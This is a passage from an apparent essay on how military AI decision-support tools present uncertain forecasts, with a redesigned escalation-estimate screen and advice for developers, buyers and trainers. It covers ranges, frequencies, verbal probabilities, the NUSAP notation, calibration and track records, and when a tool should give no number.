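*The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic, 2010) reports three studies using mock forecasts that combined a narrative with numerical probabilities. In one study, participants found a range more useful for decisions when the probability was higher and a single figure more useful when it was lower. In hindsight, participants tended to blame forecasts less and find them more credible if they had given a range. This gives analysts a reason to use ranges, but also a reason to make them too wide.

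Readers can also choose the part of a range they like. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) found in two studies that people's motives affected which values in an ambiguous range they thought more likely. The effect weakened when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. A screen should therefore show a best estimate with the range, so that an officer who wants to sail closer can't assume that 45% is as well supported as 70%.

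**Frequencies.** Writing 15% as "3 in 20" encourages readers to think of actual cases, but it can also sound more alarming. In an experiment published in 2000 by Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor, clinicians who read that 20 of every 100 similar patients would be violent were about twice as likely to refuse to discharge a patient as those who read of a 20% chance. Reducing the fraction also hides the sample size. If the evidence is 6 of 40 crises, the screen should show "6 of 40", because "3 in 20" makes the sample look half as large.

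An escalation estimate should give a number beside any probability word. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. As Friedman and colleagues recount, they told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean favourable odds. A number in brackets would have prevented the misunderstanding. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested ways of showing the numeric ranges that official US guidance assigns to probability words, with 924 people online. Readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 66% of the time when the numbers were in brackets in the text, and 32% when they saw no numbers. A pop-up note or a link to the full table helped little.

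Even with the numbers beside the word, a third of the interpretations didn't match the official band. A screen that shows both an official band and an uncertainty range adds another source of confusion. In "likely (55–80%), range 45–90%", the first pair of numbers defines the word "likely", and the second shows how uncertain the estimate is. The screen should show only the estimated number and its uncertainty range, and the officer who briefs the estimate aloud can put it into words.

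Military maps already use graded symbols to mark uncertain identity, with categories such as "assumed friend" and "suspect", and software can also blur or fade an icon. In a 2002 study by Richard Finger and Ann Bisantz, people identifying contacts as friendly or hostile did at least as well with degraded icons alone as with printed probabilities. Symbols are quick to read, but a viewer may think a faded icon means an old position or a display fault. They also show what an object is rather than what it will do, and a ship that is certainly hostile may have no orders to fire, so they suit the ships and launchers on the map better than the escalation estimate.

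**Scenarios side by side.** Showing several explanations counters a bias that Friedman found in his survey of national security officials. The officials were especially prone to believe false statements, such as that an ambiguous sign meant a threat. Their 90% judgements, described earlier, were off by 33 points, while statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, a gap of 22 points. Friedman recommends that analysts always consider several hypotheses instead of forecasting a single outcome.

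Showing three possible outcomes in boxes of equal size can suggest that they are equally likely, and any list of outcomes can look complete even when it isn't. Each box should include a rough likelihood or a note that nobody has estimated one, and the display should have a place for outcomes not listed.

**NUSAP** is a notation that Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz introduced in 1990 to describe the quality of a number used in policy. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. For an escalation estimate, the numeral could be 70 and the unit "percent chance of attack within 72 hours". The spread would be 45% to 90%, and the assessment would be "rough, and sensitive to the choice of past crises". The pedigree would be an account of who or what chose those crises and whether anyone has checked the method.

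Pedigree is the most useful part of NUSAP because a range doesn't show how an estimate was made. Two estimates can both read "70%, range 45–90%" even though experienced analysts chose the cases for one and untested software chose them for the other. Users of NUSAP often score pedigree in a table, but averaging those scores into something like "2.3 out of 4" would create another falsely precise number. They have mostly worked in fields such as climate science, medicine and food safety, so a military staff would be trying it in a new setting. Plain labels would work better than the acronym.

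### The 73.4% screen, redesigned

The original panel showed "Probability of adversary escalation within 72 hours: 73.4%". The version below, which uses invented details, is for a planner with hours available.

| Line | What the planner sees |
|---|---|
| Event and time window | Adversary forces fire on a friendly ship or aircraft between 06:00 on 14 May and 06:00 on 17 May |
| Condition | The fleet sails closer |
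| Estimate | About 70% (range 45–90%) |
| If the fleet holds position | About 40% (range 15–70%), from 4 of 10 crises |
| Basis and sample | 8 of 11 similar crises led to an attack within 72 hours; software chose the 11 |
| Data age | Missile brigade's position last confirmed 9 days ago; no satellite images on 3 of the past 7 days |
| Track record | None for attacks. For ships leaving port, 70 of 120 forecasts near 70% came true (58%) |
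| Disagreement | Naval analysts say 40% and the regional desk says 80%; they differ over what the fuel convoys mean |
| What would change it | Next satellite pass at 18:00. Launchers on the coast would raise it; a brigade still in barracks would lower it |

The first two lines make it possible to score the forecast later. The ranges are Wilson intervals rounded to the nearest five points. They don't account for a bad choice of crises, so the planner should be able to open the list of eleven and remove any that don't belong. As with any conditional forecast, sailing closer may not cause the gap between 70% and 40%.

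The data-age line addresses a problem that *Technology and tactics* (Assaad and Williams, 2026) describes in an imagined system that advises leaders on using force. The system's sensor data and intelligence reports arrive with different delays, so a recommendation can combine "data from disparate and potentially unquantified pasts". As in the Minab case, the planner needs to know when someone last confirmed the information, starting with the oldest input that could change the answer.

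The track-record line should stay on the screen because it shows a weakness in the tool that is uncomfortable for the vendor. When the tool gave a 70% chance that ships would leave port, they left about 58% of the time. That record doesn't justify cutting the attack estimate to 58%, because an attack is a different event, but it gives the planner reason to suspect that the attack estimate is overconfident too.

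The lines on basis, disagreement and what would change the estimate match the three parts of analytic confidence that Friedman and Zeckhauser distinguish. A single rating of "moderate confidence" would not show them separately.

A commander with minutes needs a shorter version:

> **Attack on our forces within 72 hours**
> The chance is about 70% (45–90%) if we sail closer and about 40% (15–70%) if we hold.
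> The estimate's main weakness is that it rests on 11 past crises and has no track record for attacks.
> Analysts' estimates range from 40% to 80%. The next useful information is due at 18:00.

Suppose the commander would accept a 30% chance of attack to get closer. Even the bottom of the 45–90% range is above that, so on this evidence the fleet shouldn't sail closer. If the mission were important enough to accept a 60% chance, the risk could be above or below the limit, and the commander could hold position until the 18:00 satellite pass.

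The planner has to choose which weak point goes on the short version, and should pick the one most likely to reverse the decision. When someone pastes the estimate into a slide, the software should include the range and the weak point with it.

### Objections to showing uncertainty

Commanders in a busy headquarters would want one answer, and they should get one, such as "about 70%". They may actually want one recommendation, which is a different request. The staff can recommend holding position because an attack would cause severe losses, and still report that an attack is far from certain.

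Ranges may also make commanders more likely to delay. The closest evidence comes from Friedman and colleagues' experiments, in which officials who saw single numbers instead of words became more willing to wait. A range might strengthen that effect, though the experiments didn't test one. The researchers note that sometimes "the right move is to act, incomplete information and all". The best protection is to show commanders what would be lost by waiting and when the next useful information will arrive, so that they don't wait for information that won't come before the deadline.

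The worry that officers will read a range selectively is justified. Including a best estimate within the range should reduce the problem but not remove it, because an officer can still quote only the "45%" in a meeting. Analysts may also widen their ranges to escape blame. A staff can limit this by scoring the best estimate against what happened, so that a wide range doesn't protect the analyst.

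The complaint about overload is the hardest to answer. Nobody has shown that officers in a crisis make better decisions with nine lines than with one. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised readers' confidence without helping them find errors. The short version is meant to reduce overload, but whether it helps is still a guess. A developer should test the old panel, the short version and the full one with officers under time pressure, and include some estimates with hidden flaws such as stale data. If officers spot the flaws no more often with the new screens than with the old panel, the developer should redesign the new screens.

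### What developers, buyers and trainers should do

Two sets of policy proposals address many of these issues, but neither sets a standard for displaying a probability. In a memo for the research institute IAPS, Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to decision-support systems. A named person would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated targets or recommended lethal force, and the systems would keep readable records of their reasoning. This would help after an incident like Minab. But it would not cover many escalation estimates, because a commander who moves a fleet closer based on a 73.4% estimate hasn't yet engaged a target.

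They also want more testing, including trials in realistic simulated "military ranges", and ways to measure whether a system follows its operators' intent. These trials could reveal data poisoning, in which an adversary corrupts the data a model learns from. But a tool can follow its operators' intent and still assign a 90% probability to events that happen 60% of the time, so developers also need to run the calibration tests described earlier and publish the results.

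The memo proposes purchasing standards that would require systems to produce faithful records of their reasoning and vendors to declare the limits of what anyone can interpret. Those records belong with auditors and planners more than on the commander's screen. The memo's example includes "confidence levels" but no account of how anyone checked them, so a buyer who copied it into a contract could receive the 73.4% panel. The contract should require the vendor to state how many resolved cases support each kind of estimate, justify the size of the rounding steps, and let the tool return no estimate.

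Commanders could use CSET's advice sooner. CSET recommends that they qualify operators, recertify units regularly, appoint an officer responsible for AI in each unit, and decide in advance when and where staff may use a tool. It also tells users that they can't be certain what an enemy will do. CSET wants forces to be ready to adapt software settings as conditions change, but a tool's track record may no longer apply once its settings change. It also wants units to document AI failures, which is valuable, but a record of failures alone can't show whether forecasts are calibrated. To learn how often a 70% forecast comes true, a unit also has to record successes and uneventful weeks.

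Assaad and Williams want trained experts to review a system's safety before anyone uses it, and to have the power to stop the project. The experts would also name in advance the events that would require a new review. For an escalation tool, those events should include a new model version, a new adversary and the loss of a major sensor.

Of the improvements with good evidence, training takes the least effort. Friedman gave a random group of officials about two minutes of reading, which showed how overconfident earlier participants had been and explained that almost all of them would have scored better with less certainty. The group's average Brier score was 0.274, better than the 0.291 for officials who didn't read it. But the trained officials still did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. They need repeated practice with feedback, which Friedman couldn't provide because each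 official took only one survey.

In the tournament, an hour of randomly assigned training increased the number of bands that forecasters could use reliably, and so did working in a team. Education and numeracy made no clear difference once the researchers allowed for forecasting skill, so trainers don't have to look for mathematicians.

### When a tool should give no number

A tool should not give a probability when the event is undefined, when the tool has no relevant cases to draw on, or when its inputs come from an adversary or sensor it was not tested on. It should also withhold one when the only basis is the share of simulated runs in which the event occurred, or when reasonable reference classes produce estimates on both sides of every threshold the commander cares about. Most estimates of nuclear use have at least one of these problems.

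A blank space is also risky because a reader may think it means the danger is low, much as some staff took silence from Maven as a sign that its data were sound. The screen should display "No estimate: no comparable cases" and then what the staff knows. This could include the warning signs they have seen, the date of each, two or three explanations that fit those signs, and the threshold at which the plan would change.

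The commander still has to judge whether the danger is above that threshold, so an experienced officer can offer a rough figure when the software can't, provided the display attributes it to the officer: "Colonel's judgement, no comparable cases: about 1 in 5". The commander can then ask the colonel why the figure isn't 1 in 20.
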